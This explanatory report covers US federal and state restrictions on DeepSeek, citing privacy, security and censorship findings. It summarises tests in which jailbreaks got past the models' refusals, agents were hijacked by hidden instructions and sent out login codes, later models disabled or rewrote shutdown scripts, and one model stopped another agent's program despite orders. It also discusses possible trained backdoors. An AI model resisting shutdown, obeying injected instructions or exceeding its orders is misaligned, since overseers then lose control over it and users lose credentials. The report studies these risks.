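NowSecure (2025), an American company that tests mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones and recorded its connections. The app sent chats to DeepSeek's own address. It also sent technical data about the phone to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. South Korea's privacy regulator later made its own finding about transfers to ByteDance. One Volcengine address led to a machine in the United States, on the network of an American telecommunications company. NowSecure warned that the machine's location proves little about where data ends up, because a Chinese owner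 can process or read the data from China.

The technical data that the DeepSeek app collected can identify people. It included the device name, which on many iPhones contains the owner's name. NowSecure gave the example of two people who ask DeepSeek the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student, while the other has a new iPad on FirstNet, the network for American emergency services, and so looks like a target for espionage. NowSecure acknowledged that the example was contrived and that many other apps collect data in the same way.

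### The China Mobile code

Researchers at Feroot Security, a Canadian company, deciphered a heavily disguised script on the login page of DeepSeek's website and found links to computer systems that belong to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. Tsarynny (2025), in *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom*, wrote that the code could send login details to China Mobile. In 2019, the US communications regulator had refused China Mobile permission to operate in the country because of its links to the Chinese state.

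The Associated Press asked two academic specialists, Serge Egelman of Berkeley and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, to check the finding, and both confirmed that the links existed. However, neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, and none of them examined the phone app. Reardon thought the code probably became active for some users or login methods. It may, for example, serve people who sign in with a Chinese phone number, but the researchers did not establish this.

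Tsarynny, who runs Feroot, told the Associated Press that it was "hard to believe that something like this was accidental". The link to a phone company's login service was probably deliberate, since someone had to write the code, but that is not evidence of spying on Americans. The script also collected details that identify a visitor's device, as websites around the world do for security and advertising.

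Feroot's finding had more political influence than its strength justified. The push for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act came after the reports about China Mobile, according to Fortune (2025). In April, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP went well beyond what Feroot had found. The press release for their report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), accuses the company of covertly funnelling American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek told its users that their data went to China, so "covertly" is a poor description of the main transfer. The studies of DeepSeek's software could not establish whether the Party ever received any of the data.

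### Can the Chinese state obtain the data?

This claim depends mostly on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and individuals for this help. Neither article mentions stored data or requires a court's approval. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

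American officials usually read these provisions as giving the state a right to whatever it wants. The Tennessee AI Advisory Council, for example, wrote that Chinese law requires companies to share any data the government requests. Scholars are more divided. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security policy, argued on the website Lawfare in 2017 that the law gave companies and citizens a duty to help with intelligence work, whereas earlier laws had mainly been about defending against foreign spies. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's China centre has read Article 7 more narrowly, as a vague statement of duty that people often overstate. But he also thinks the wording matters little, because Chinese law does not effectively limit what the security services can demand. In 2019, when the telecommunications company Huawei relied on a legal opinion that no Chinese law could force it to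 spy, Donald Clarke of George Washington University similarly argued that a company has no practical way to refuse the party-state, whatever the statutes say.

On Tanner's reading of the statute, DeepSeek has a legal duty to help. Daum and Clarke disagree, but the company might have to help even if they are right, so neither reading offers much reassurance to a foreign agency whose staff use DeepSeek.

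On 6 February 2025, after several countries had restricted DeepSeek, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the data claim. He said that China protects data privacy in accordance with the law, and has never required and will never require companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. His reply did not address legal requests for data, which worry foreign governments most. The government could make such a request under the National Intelligence Law without breaking this promise.

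DeepSeek also reserves the right to give users' information to public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. American AI companies have much the same clause in their policies, but the difference for an American agency is that requests to DeepSeek could come from the Chinese government.

None of the studies of DeepSeek documents a case in which Chinese officials read a user's chats. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it has not happened, because Article 7 requires secrecy and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one. The claim is therefore best understood as a judgement about what the Chinese state could do, and the evidence for that narrower claim is good.

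### How insecure was the service?

The worst security failure that researchers found was on DeepSeek's own servers. Wiz, an American cloud security company, took only minutes to find a database there that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January 2025, with users' chats in readable text and secret keys that programs use to identify themselves to DeepSeek. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it, and perhaps copied passwords and files from the server as well.

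Wiz's researchers looked at the database's contents but did not try more intrusive commands. They told DeepSeek, which closed the database promptly. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* dates the discovery to earlier in January. Nobody has published evidence on whether anyone else accessed the database first.

This is strong evidence of careless security at a company that had suddenly gained millions of users. It also makes the argument about Chinese law somewhat less important, because for at least part of January a foreign intelligence service could have read the chats without DeepSeek's cooperation. It is a weaker reason for a lasting ban, because the company fixed the fault before most governments acted.

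NowSecure found several weaknesses in the iPhone app. DeepSeek had switched off Apple's built-in protection against apps sending data over unencrypted connections. When a user first opened the app, it sent some details of the device without encryption, and it continued even when the researchers were actively intercepting the traffic. The app encrypted some data with 3DES, an obsolete method, using a key written into the app itself, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. The researchers also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone.

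These faults were real, but NowSecure's summary makes them sound worse than its detailed findings do. In its list of connections, the addresses that carried chats used encryption, and the two clearly unencrypted addresses belonged to a device-profiling service. The data the researchers decrypted with the hidden key was a user ID generated by the app. Recovering the password generally required physical access to the unlocked phone. NowSecure sells this kind of testing and invited readers to contact it about its services, but it also published enough technical detail for others to check its work, including the program it used to monitor the encryption.

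The Tennessee council reported similar faults in the Android app, including fixed encryption keys and a flaw that could let an attacker alter its database. It relied on a security company's published analysis and did not test the app.

None of these studies ran the same tests on an American chatbot. They show that DeepSeek's service had serious faults in early 2025, but not how much worse it was than ChatGPT's.

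### How easily did the model give harmful answers?

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as one for help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets past this training. Cisco, the American network equipment company, and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania tested how often jailbreaks worked on R1. They took 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection, and reworded them with an automated method, and R1 blocked none of them. The report came out on 31 January, according to Fortune (2025), a day after Tennessee's block.

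Many accounts repeated R1's 100 percent failure rate without giving the results for other models. OpenAI's o1 failed 26 percent of the time, SecurityWeek reported, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Llama 3.1, an American model whose weights Meta gives away, failed 96 percent of the time, according to Futurism. The test used 50 requests, so R1 and Llama were only two answers apart. That difference could be chance, because a model that normally blocks 4 percent of such requests would block none in a random sample of 50 about one time in eight. The test therefore shows that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than the best closed American models, but not that it was worse than Llama.

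Tennessee's council misreported Cisco's comparison. It said that 14 percent of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded, although the lowest success rate in Cisco's test was 26 percent, for o1. The council had probably copied the share of attacks that GPT-4o blocked, which would mean that 86 percent succeeded.

Cisco's own researchers have since argued, in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), that attack success rates like this one, measured on single requests, may be too weak a basis for security decisions. When they continued attacks over several turns of conversation, the models' ranking changed, and the attacks also succeeded against leading closed models.

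It is also unclear how much jailbreaks matter when the users are a government's own staff. Jailbreaks mainly help people who want to do harm, and a civil servant who asks for a summary of a report has no reason to use one. An agency would have more reason to worry if it let the public use a chatbot built on R1.

### The US government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published its results on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, had banned DeepSeek from its own equipment at least six months earlier. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and three closed American models. It ran the models from their weights instead of using the developers' online services, according to *DeepSeek AI Models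 Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The results therefore apply to a copy of DeepSeek on an American server.

The test most relevant to an office involved AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as sorting email. In what CAISI calls agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email telling it to send the attacker its user's password. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulated offices, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. R1 tried to send out two-step login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American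 models, according to Ticong.

CAISI also repeated the jailbreak comparison and found that, with a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Some of this gap may reflect improvements in American models during 2025, since o1 had failed a quarter of Cisco's tests in January.

CAISI had a political task as well as a technical one. President Trump's AI plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But the centre itself called the results preliminary and acknowledged that its measures had known limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Still, small flaws in method are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 12 to one, and the hijacking result is probably the best published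 reason for keeping DeepSeek's models of that period out of office software.

### Censorship and propaganda

Taipei Times (2025) reported the House committee's claim that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85 percent of its responses to suit the Chinese Communist Party. That figure makes sense only for questions on subjects the committee discussed, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong, democracy and human rights, since most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

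CAISI's figures are much lower because it measured only how often a model repeated misleading claims that the Party promotes. The committee would count a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre as suppression, but CAISI's measure would not include it because a refusal repeats no false claim. In one set of questions, V3.1 repeated such claims in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that R1-0528 agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, did about the same, so the problem is not limited to DeepSeek.

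The committee described two forms of this censorship: automatic filters and biases built into the chatbot. Running the weights elsewhere avoids any filter on DeepSeek's servers, but NowSecure warned that the censorship trained into the model stays unless someone modifies it. That would matter much more to a diplomat who wanted a briefing on Taiwan than to someone who wanted help with a formula.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

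By 2026 DeepSeek's models had become better at refusing plain requests for harmful help. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, tested V4 Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. They reported in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct request, but that 98 to 100 percent of requests in each area succeeded when they used jailbreaks. Someone had already publicly shared one of these jailbreaks for an earlier DeepSeek model. The researchers also pointed out that a developer can correct a model on its own servers but not the copies people have already downloaded.

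The government's test of the same model measured ability and cost. CAISI (2026) judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found an American model 35 percent cheaper than DeepSeek's best. Tennessee's council had expected vendors to adopt DeepSeek's models because of their low prices.

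Two Chinese organisations published tests of newer versions in the autumn, too late to have influenced the July DHS order. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, tested V4.1 Flash as an agent. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The rate fell to 2 percent when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. In another task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere.

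Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that an August version of V4 Pro also rewrote shutdown scripts, in 40 percent of the relevant cases. Concordia AI urged caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The model was safer than the April version, and its dangerous abilities were below those of the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance and DeepSeek could not change the findings.

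### Could the weights hide something?

DHS said in its order that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", as Bot Mutiny reported. This could mean either that ordinary malicious code comes packaged with the model or that the developer trained the model to misbehave in certain circumstances.

The weights are numbers, but a model often comes with small programs that help a computer load it. *DeepSh\*t*, an analysis by the AI security company HiddenLayer, warns that running R1 locally can be risky if the operator turns on a setting that lets the computer execute this code. Operators can read the code first or leave the setting off, a precaution that makes sense for a model from any country.

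Trained misbehaviour is much harder to find. A developer could, in principle, train a model to insert a security hole into its code only when a certain word appears. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights as they would read a program, and testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so a clean test can't rule out such a backdoor.

The closest thing to a positive finding came from the American security company CrowdStrike in November 2025. Its researchers asked R1, running from its weights, to write code. Normally 19 percent of the results had serious security holes, but the figure rose to about 27 percent when they added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. It thought the effect might be an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. An agency that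 needs secure code might be just as concerned about accidental flaws as deliberate ones.

No study described here found a deliberate backdoor in DeepSeek's weights. The evidence can't settle whether one exists, so the case for banning the weights on this ground depends on how much one trusts the developer. Distrust is a legitimate basis for a decision about sensitive systems, but officials who rely on it should say so rather than imply that a backdoor has been found.

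### What an American server changes

NowSecure told organisations to remove the iPhone app, but suggested they could still use DeepSeek's model on their own computers or through a company such as Microsoft. This was sound advice for the faults it had found, because neither option depends on DeepSeek's app, login page or database.

| Finding | Does it hold for weights on an American server? | American models in the same study |
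|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores chats in China | No | Not compared |
| Wiz: database without a password | No | Not compared |
| Feroot: code linked to China Mobile | No | Not compared |
| NowSecure: weak encryption in the iPhone app | No | Not compared |
| Cisco: R1 blocked no jailbreaks | Yes, unless the operator adds filters | Attacks succeeded 26 to 96 percent of the time |
| CAISI: agents follow an attacker's instructions | Yes | About one-twelfth as often |
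| CAISI: model repeats the Party's claims | Yes | About a quarter as often |

Running the model on an American server can make it less safe. DeepSeek and other companies can add guardrails, which are extra filters that check requests and answers, but these don't come with the weights. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails. Without them, it broke safety rules much more often and rewrote shutdown scripts 40 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent with them. Guardrails also raised its safety scores under attack by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the subject. An agency that moves from DeepSeek's service to its own copy therefore protects its data but has to supply its own filters.

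In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, CAISI noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. This is also true of American open-weight models, so a rule against DeepSeek's weights on this ground alone would apply equally to Llama or gpt-oss. The hijacking results are a better reason to single out DeepSeek, but they describe models from 2025, and an agency would need new tests to know whether they still hold.

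## How did US states restrict DeepSeek?

State governments could restrict DeepSeek quickly because many already had a procedure for banning Chinese apps. They had drawn up lists of forbidden software when they acted against TikTok in 2022 and 2023, and several added DeepSeek to their lists in early 2025. By early 2026, about 17 states had restricted DeepSeek across their executive branches, and individual departments had done so in at least three more. These rules applied to the states' own staff, equipment and networks, so companies and residents could still use DeepSeek.

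### The spread from state to state

Tennessee's technology department, Strategic Technology Solutions, blocked DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a ban the next day, and StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) calls Texas the first state to act. Tennessee's block got little attention because its governor did not announce a ban until 6 March, the date StateTech gives for Tennessee's ban.

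Florida may have been earlier than both. Under a 2023 law, its Department of Management Services keeps a list of foreign-owned apps that public employers must block. The department released an updated list on 29 January, according to the law firm Weiss Serota Helfman, but it is unclear whether DeepSeek was on it. Three weeks later the state's chief financial officer, Jimmy Patronis, banned DeepSeek in the Department of Financial Services, according to California Insider's *Florida CFO Bans DeepSeek From State’s Department of Financial Services*. He probably would not have needed to if the state list already covered it.

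Governor Abbott put DeepSeek on Texas's list of prohibited technologies along with two social media apps, RedNote and Lemon8, and three stock-trading apps, Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. The list binds contractors as well as employees. It also covers personal devices they use for work, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025). Georgia's technology authority later told agencies to stop using the same six apps, WSB-TV reported, so it probably copied them from Texas.

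New York followed on 10 February. Its chief information officer, Dru Rai, presented the ban as applying an AI policy the state had adopted more than a year earlier, according to Government Technology's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?* Virginia's governor signed an executive order on 11 February. Gottheimer and LaHood, who sponsored the DeepSeek bill in the US House, then wrote to 47 governors about the risk. They presumably left out Texas, New York and Virginia. If so, they also wrote to Tennessee, which had already blocked the app.

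Official documents confirm the measures in Tennessee, Texas, Virginia, Oregon, Arkansas and Kansas. The other entries in the table depend on press and legal reports.

| Date | State | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Tennessee | Block by the technology department |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas | Governor's order adding DeepSeek to a standing list |
| 10 February 2025 | New York | Governor's ban, under an existing AI policy |
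| 11 February 2025 | Virginia | Executive order |
| 12 February 2025 | Oregon | Memo from the state technology office |
| 19 February 2025 | Iowa | Governor's directive to the Department of Management |
| By March 2025 | Georgia | Memo from the technology authority |
| March 2025 | South Dakota | Ban under a 2023 executive order |
| 5 March 2025 | Nebraska | Executive order on apps tied to the Chinese Communist Party |
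| 6 March 2025 | Arkansas | Network block by the state cyber office |
| 21 March 2025 | Oklahoma | Chief information officer's ban, at the governor's request |
| 26 March 2025 | Alabama | Governor's memo to agencies |
| By mid-April 2025 | North Dakota | Block by the technology department |
| 8 April 2025 | Kansas | Statute, in force from 1 July |
| 13 October 2025 | Louisiana | Executive order |

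BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* adds North Carolina and Nevada but gives no date or legal instrument for either. It also lists Pennsylvania, where only the state Treasury had acted. In Montana, the attorney general banned DeepSeek on state Department of Justice devices, according to MeriTalk.

Some states later extended their rules to DeepSeek's competitors. In January 2026 Abbott (2026) put the new Texas Cyber Command in charge of proposing additions to the Texas list, and the state added 26 companies and organisations after the command assessed the threat. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* names Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (which makes GLM) among them. The additions made the Texas rule more consistent, since federal testers had found that a Kimi model repeated the Chinese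 Communist Party's claims about as often as DeepSeek's did. When the Texas Department of Transportation (2026) issued its own version of the list in February, it included the subsidiaries and affiliates of every company named.

### What a block, an order and a statute can each do

A technology department can act fastest because it already controls the equipment. Oregon's technology office had already finished its part of the work when it explained its decision in a memo of 12 February. The State of Oregon (2025) described DeepSeek AI as a "generative artificial intelligence platform, developed in China". It based its decision on the amount of data DeepSeek collects, the Chinese government's access to stored data, and security flaws. A block needs no penalty, but it covers only the networks and devices that the department manages, and officials can impose or lift it quietly.

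A governor's order can also set rules for people, including contractors and staff whose equipment the technology department does not run. Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) has the clearest text of this kind. It bans the DeepSeek app and "any other application" by the same company, except for public safety purposes that the state's public safety secretary has certified. The order sets no penalty, so breaches would presumably be handled through ordinary staff discipline or under the contract. Youngkin required each executive agency to confirm in writing by 18 February that it had complied. He also told the state's technology agency to restrict access to DeepSeek's websites and apps.

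The order is weaker outside the executive branch, where other parts of the state government had to comply but could do so "in the manner which best suits" their technology. James Madison University's *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a notice to faculty, staff and affiliates, applied the ban to all university equipment and to both wired and wireless networks, although the order's ban on network use mentions only wireless ones. The order barely addresses open weights. A Virginia state employee could probably use an app that an American company built around R1, because DeepSeek did not develop the app. A later governor can cancel the order on their own authority.

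A statute lasts longer and can bind every state agency, but it takes time to pass. Kansas legislators took up a bill on 6 February, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act prohibiting the use of artificial intelligence platforms of concern* (2025). At a committee hearing on 17 February, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed the bill, and the head of State Armor, which campaigns for state laws against Chinese influence, supported it. The House passed it 95 to 27.

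Before that vote, the bill's sponsor, Nick Hoheisel, removed a sentence that would have banned any app "that allows users to access" a forbidden AI platform, according to Startland News' *Kansas legislation banning DeepSeek passes to state Senate* (2025). Read literally, the sentence would have banned web browsers.

The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025) forbids the use of an "artificial intelligence platform of concern" on state devices and networks, and requires agencies to delete any accounts they have on such platforms. The term covers "the artificial intelligence model commonly referred to as DeepSeek", any other model that the company, its subsidiaries or its successors own or control, and any model that a country of concern controls, directly or indirectly. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong but not Taiwan), Cuba, Iran, North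 Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

The Kansas law is broader than Virginia's order because it names a model and not just an app. A state employee who opens R1 on an American cloud service is still using the model commonly called DeepSeek. It is less clear whether the law covers a product that a vendor has built from DeepSeek's weights and renamed, because DeepSeek no longer controls it and nobody commonly calls it DeepSeek. The provision on countries is also unclear. Alibaba is a private company, so its models fall under the law only if the Chinese state controls them indirectly. The law does not define control or assign an official to decide whether it exists.

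Agencies may use a forbidden platform for law enforcement or cybersecurity investigations. There is no exception for research, although the US Energy Department allowed one at its laboratories. Kansas's definition of a state agency is broad and probably includes the state universities. A computer scientist at one of them who wanted to test R1 for security flaws would then have to argue that the test is a cybersecurity investigation. Like the Virginia order, the section on AI has no penalty. It also does not require agencies to report on compliance.

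### How Tennessee studied DeepSeek after blocking it

Tennessee published much more about its decision than other states did. The Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *Status Report to the General Assembly* (2025) includes the minutes of the council's meeting on 29 January. Jim Bryson, the state's finance commissioner and co-chair of the council, asked Prasanna Balaprakash to explain DeepSeek. Balaprakash directs AI programmes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research centre in the state. Council members raised concerns about privacy and the misuse of foreign models. They voted unanimously to have a small group study DeepSeek and to write to Tennessee's members of Congress.

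The minutes record no decision to block the app, but members discussed it, according to the timeline in the council's later assessment. Strategic Technology Solutions imposed the block the following day. Its head, Stephanie Dedmon, co-chaired the council, and as the state's chief information officer she did not need the council's vote.

The study group met on 11 and 20 February, and the assessment ran from 15 February to 25 March. On 5 March, before the assessment ended, the state emailed its employees about DeepSeek's dangers, and Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti, who had attended the January meeting, warned the public. In *TN AG Warns Consumers* (2025), the Tennessee Attorney General's Office told residents that Chinese intelligence agencies could readily obtain their data, but it only urged caution, since the state's ban did not apply to them.

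Governor Bill Lee announced the ban the next day and added Manus, a Chinese AI agent. The Office of the Tennessee Governor's *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025) describes Manus as owned by Alibaba and launched "earlier today". It lists the same threats for both products, including biased output and security vulnerabilities, though hardly anyone could have tested Manus for these in a few hours. The ownership claim was wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that a start-up called Butterfly Effect had made Manus, using Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Lee's office may have mistaken Alibaba, which supplied one component, for the owner.

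Balaprakash presented the assessment to the council on 2 April. Cody York, chief information officer of Rutherford County, and other members objected to the terms "toxic content" and "hate speech" and asked for definitions and examples. The assessment gives a rate for profanity and hate speech without defining either.

In its assessment, the Tennessee AI Advisory Council advised the state to extend the block to DeepSeek's variants and to remind staff about the risks of unapproved AI during their regular computer training. Its most useful proposal was to ban DeepSeek-based models in vendors' contracts. DHS later applied a similar ban to federal civilian agencies in the order it published in October 2026. The council's May 2025 status report still listed vendor vetting as a "potential" policy, so Tennessee had probably not yet made it a general rule.

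The assessment is poorly researched. Four of its 19 numbered references repeat earlier ones. Of the 15 different pages it cites, 13 are news and trade articles, security companies' web pages and a press release. The other two are a think tank's page and a list of AI tools that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has approved. The assessment relies on findings from Cisco and Wiz but cites neither company's own report. Its use of secondhand sources may explain why the council printed the wrong jailbreak figure for GPT-4o. The assessment also cites nothing from Oak Ridge, although the council had wanted the group to use Balaprakash's research there.

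Many of the most alarming numbers seem to come from a single study by Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products, including the findings that R1 failed 83 percent of bias tests and wrote insecure or malicious code in 78 percent of cybersecurity tests. The assessment cites the study's press release and three news articles that appear to cover the same work, which makes one company's result look like agreement among several sources.

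Some of the assessment's reasoning is also bad. It claims that China's intelligence law creates "pathways for extremist groups" to obtain the model's output, but that law is about helping state agencies, and extremists can download the model themselves. It suggests that the malicious code R1 wrote could include instructions for chemical or biological agents, which does not follow from a test of computer code. It gives the jailbreak success rate as 100 percent in one place and 91 percent in another, without explaining the difference.

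DeepSeek stored data in China and had left a database open. Both facts were public by the end of January and were enough reason to keep the app off state computers. But the assessment added little evidence of its own, so a state that cited it to support its own ban would mostly be relying on press reports.

### The attorneys general who wrote to Congress

On 6 March 2025, the day of Lee's announcement, the attorneys general of 21 states asked the leaders of both houses of Congress to pass the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Austin Knudsen of Montana led the group, and all of them were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *AGs Urge Congress to Ban DeepSeek AI from Government Devices*. The state bans were less partisan, since the Democratic governors of New York and Kansas had also approved bans.

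The Montana Department of Justice's *Support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), a letter from attorneys general, is mostly about Chinese espionage in general. It cites the theft of information from the US Treasury, a campaign against people who work in government and politics, and the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. These are good reasons to worry about China, but none involved DeepSeek. For DeepSeek itself, the attorneys general relied on one ABC News article of 5 February about code that could send users' data to the Chinese government. They concluded that the app "appears to be another tool for Chinese spies".

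That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers who tested the China Mobile code had not seen it send any data to the company. Virginia's attorney general signed the letter, although Virginia's order more cautiously describes the same discovery as raising the "possibility" that the Chinese government could get users' data.

The attorneys general also pointed to governments that had already acted, including Canada, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan, and to the TikTok law as a precedent. Seven of the attorneys general, including those of Ohio, Missouri and Utah, came from states with no known restriction on DeepSeek. An attorney general can usually advise a governor but not order the whole state government to drop an app. Knudsen's ban covered only one department. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, who also signed, had more direct power over DeepSeek and was already investigating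 its privacy practices.

### Rules that do not single out China

No state is known to have formally refused to restrict DeepSeek. Oregon's legislature considered House Bill 3936, which originally would have barred AI from state systems if its developer or owner was a company registered abroad, according to McSpaden's *HB 3936 Staff Measure Summary*. That would have excluded French and Canadian models as well as Chinese ones.

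An amendment in April 2025 replaced the general rule with a list of "covered vendors". The Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to HB 3936* (2025) lists five Chinese companies (Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and ZTE) and one Russian company (Kaspersky), along with their affiliates and successors, but not DeepSeek. Oregon's governor signed the bill on 24 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Plural Policy's *HB 3936* (2025). Unless legislators added DeepSeek before the final vote, the law does not cover the company that had caused most of the alarm, and Oregon still relies on its technology office's decision of February 2025.

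In October 2025, Louisiana Governor Jeff Landry issued an order barring AI tied to the Chinese Communist Party from state agencies, public schools and universities, according to MeriTalk's *Louisiana Bans CCP-Linked AI, Sets Restrictions on Other AI*. The order also requires agencies to get the chief information officer's approval before using any AI, and it paused new AI contracts until the state had security policies in place, The Center Square reported. The approval rule means officials do not have to notice each new Chinese product in time to ban it, but they must also review every harmless American one.

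California, which appears on neither StateTech's list nor BGR's, has made rules for AI suppliers in general. Fredly (2026) reported in *Newsom Signs Order Requiring AI Companies to Prevent Misuse* that Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies in March 2026 to recommend certifications in which AI companies seeking state business would explain how they prevent misuse. But the order covers harms such as illegal content and does not address the fear that a foreign government will read state data.

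Jim Coyle of Lookout, a company that sells data security to governments, wanted them to stop data from leaving the country, whichever app sends it. Coyle told Government Technology that millions of apps communicate with servers in China and that banning one or two famous ones missed the larger problem. Coyle's example was Temu, a Chinese shopping app that few officials had complained about. A rule against such transfers would keep the DeepSeek app off state devices while allowing R1 on an American server, and it would have covered Temu in early 2025. Texas did not add Temu's owner to its list until January 2026.

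## What did Congress propose, and what did it enact?

Twenty-one attorneys general urged Congress in March 2025 to pass a DeepSeek bill. The bill was still in a House committee in late July 2026, when DHS issued the order that it published that October. Meanwhile, Congress restricted DeepSeek through two sections of the annual defence act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. One covers the Defense Department and its contractors, and the other covers some of the intelligence agencies' computer systems. Congress left civilian departments such as the Treasury and Agriculture to decide for themselves.

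### The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act

Gottheimer and LaHood announced their bill on 6 February 2025, and its official text, H.R. 1121, is dated the next day. Sixteen other House members sponsored it from the start, including John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP. Of the 18 sponsors, 12 were Democrats, although only Republican attorneys general signed the letter supporting the bill. The Senate companion bill, S. 765, has the same terms, according to *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, a summary on the legislation-tracking website Congress Docket.

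The bill would have given the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days after it became law to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove DeepSeek from their information technology. The director would first have consulted the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the government's purchasing and cybersecurity agencies. Agencies would have needed more time to comply once the standards were written. With TikTok, OMB gave them another 30 days to remove the app.

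"Executive agencies" includes both military departments and civilian agencies, so the bill would have set one rule for almost the whole executive branch. It required agencies to remove the DeepSeek application but didn't forbid purchases. Whether an agency could buy a customer-service tool built on R1 would have depended on whether OMB treated the tool as a form of that application.

The bill defined the "covered application" as the DeepSeek application or any successor that High-Flyer, or "an entity owned by High Flyer", develops or provides. This definition assumes that High-Flyer owns DeepSeek. Inside Global Tech describes the fund as the owner, but other accounts call it only the funder. If Liang owned DeepSeek personally and the company released a new app under another name, a lawyer could argue that the bill did not cover the app because no entity owned by High-Flyer had developed it.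 Congress later avoided this problem in the defence act by also covering companies that High-Flyer funds or supports.

The bill would have required OMB's standards to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. Any agency using an exception would have had to take steps to reduce the risk and document them. The research exception was narrow. A government analyst testing R1 for hidden flaws would probably qualify as a security researcher, but a scientist at a federal health agency adapting R1 to read medical records probably would not, even if the model ran on a computer with no internet connection. For open-weight research, this narrowness is the main objection to the bill, but it matters only if "the DeepSeek application" includes downloaded weights, which is unclear.

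The sponsors said the Chinese government could use the app for surveillance and misinformation, ABC News reported. National News Desk's *Lawmakers push to ban DeepSeek on government devices, mirroring TikTok concerns* quotes Gottheimer calling the situation "a five-alarm national security fire" and reports the discovery of code linked to China Mobile. The alarm was out of proportion to that discovery, and the sponsors could have made a sounder case by citing DeepSeek's own privacy policy.

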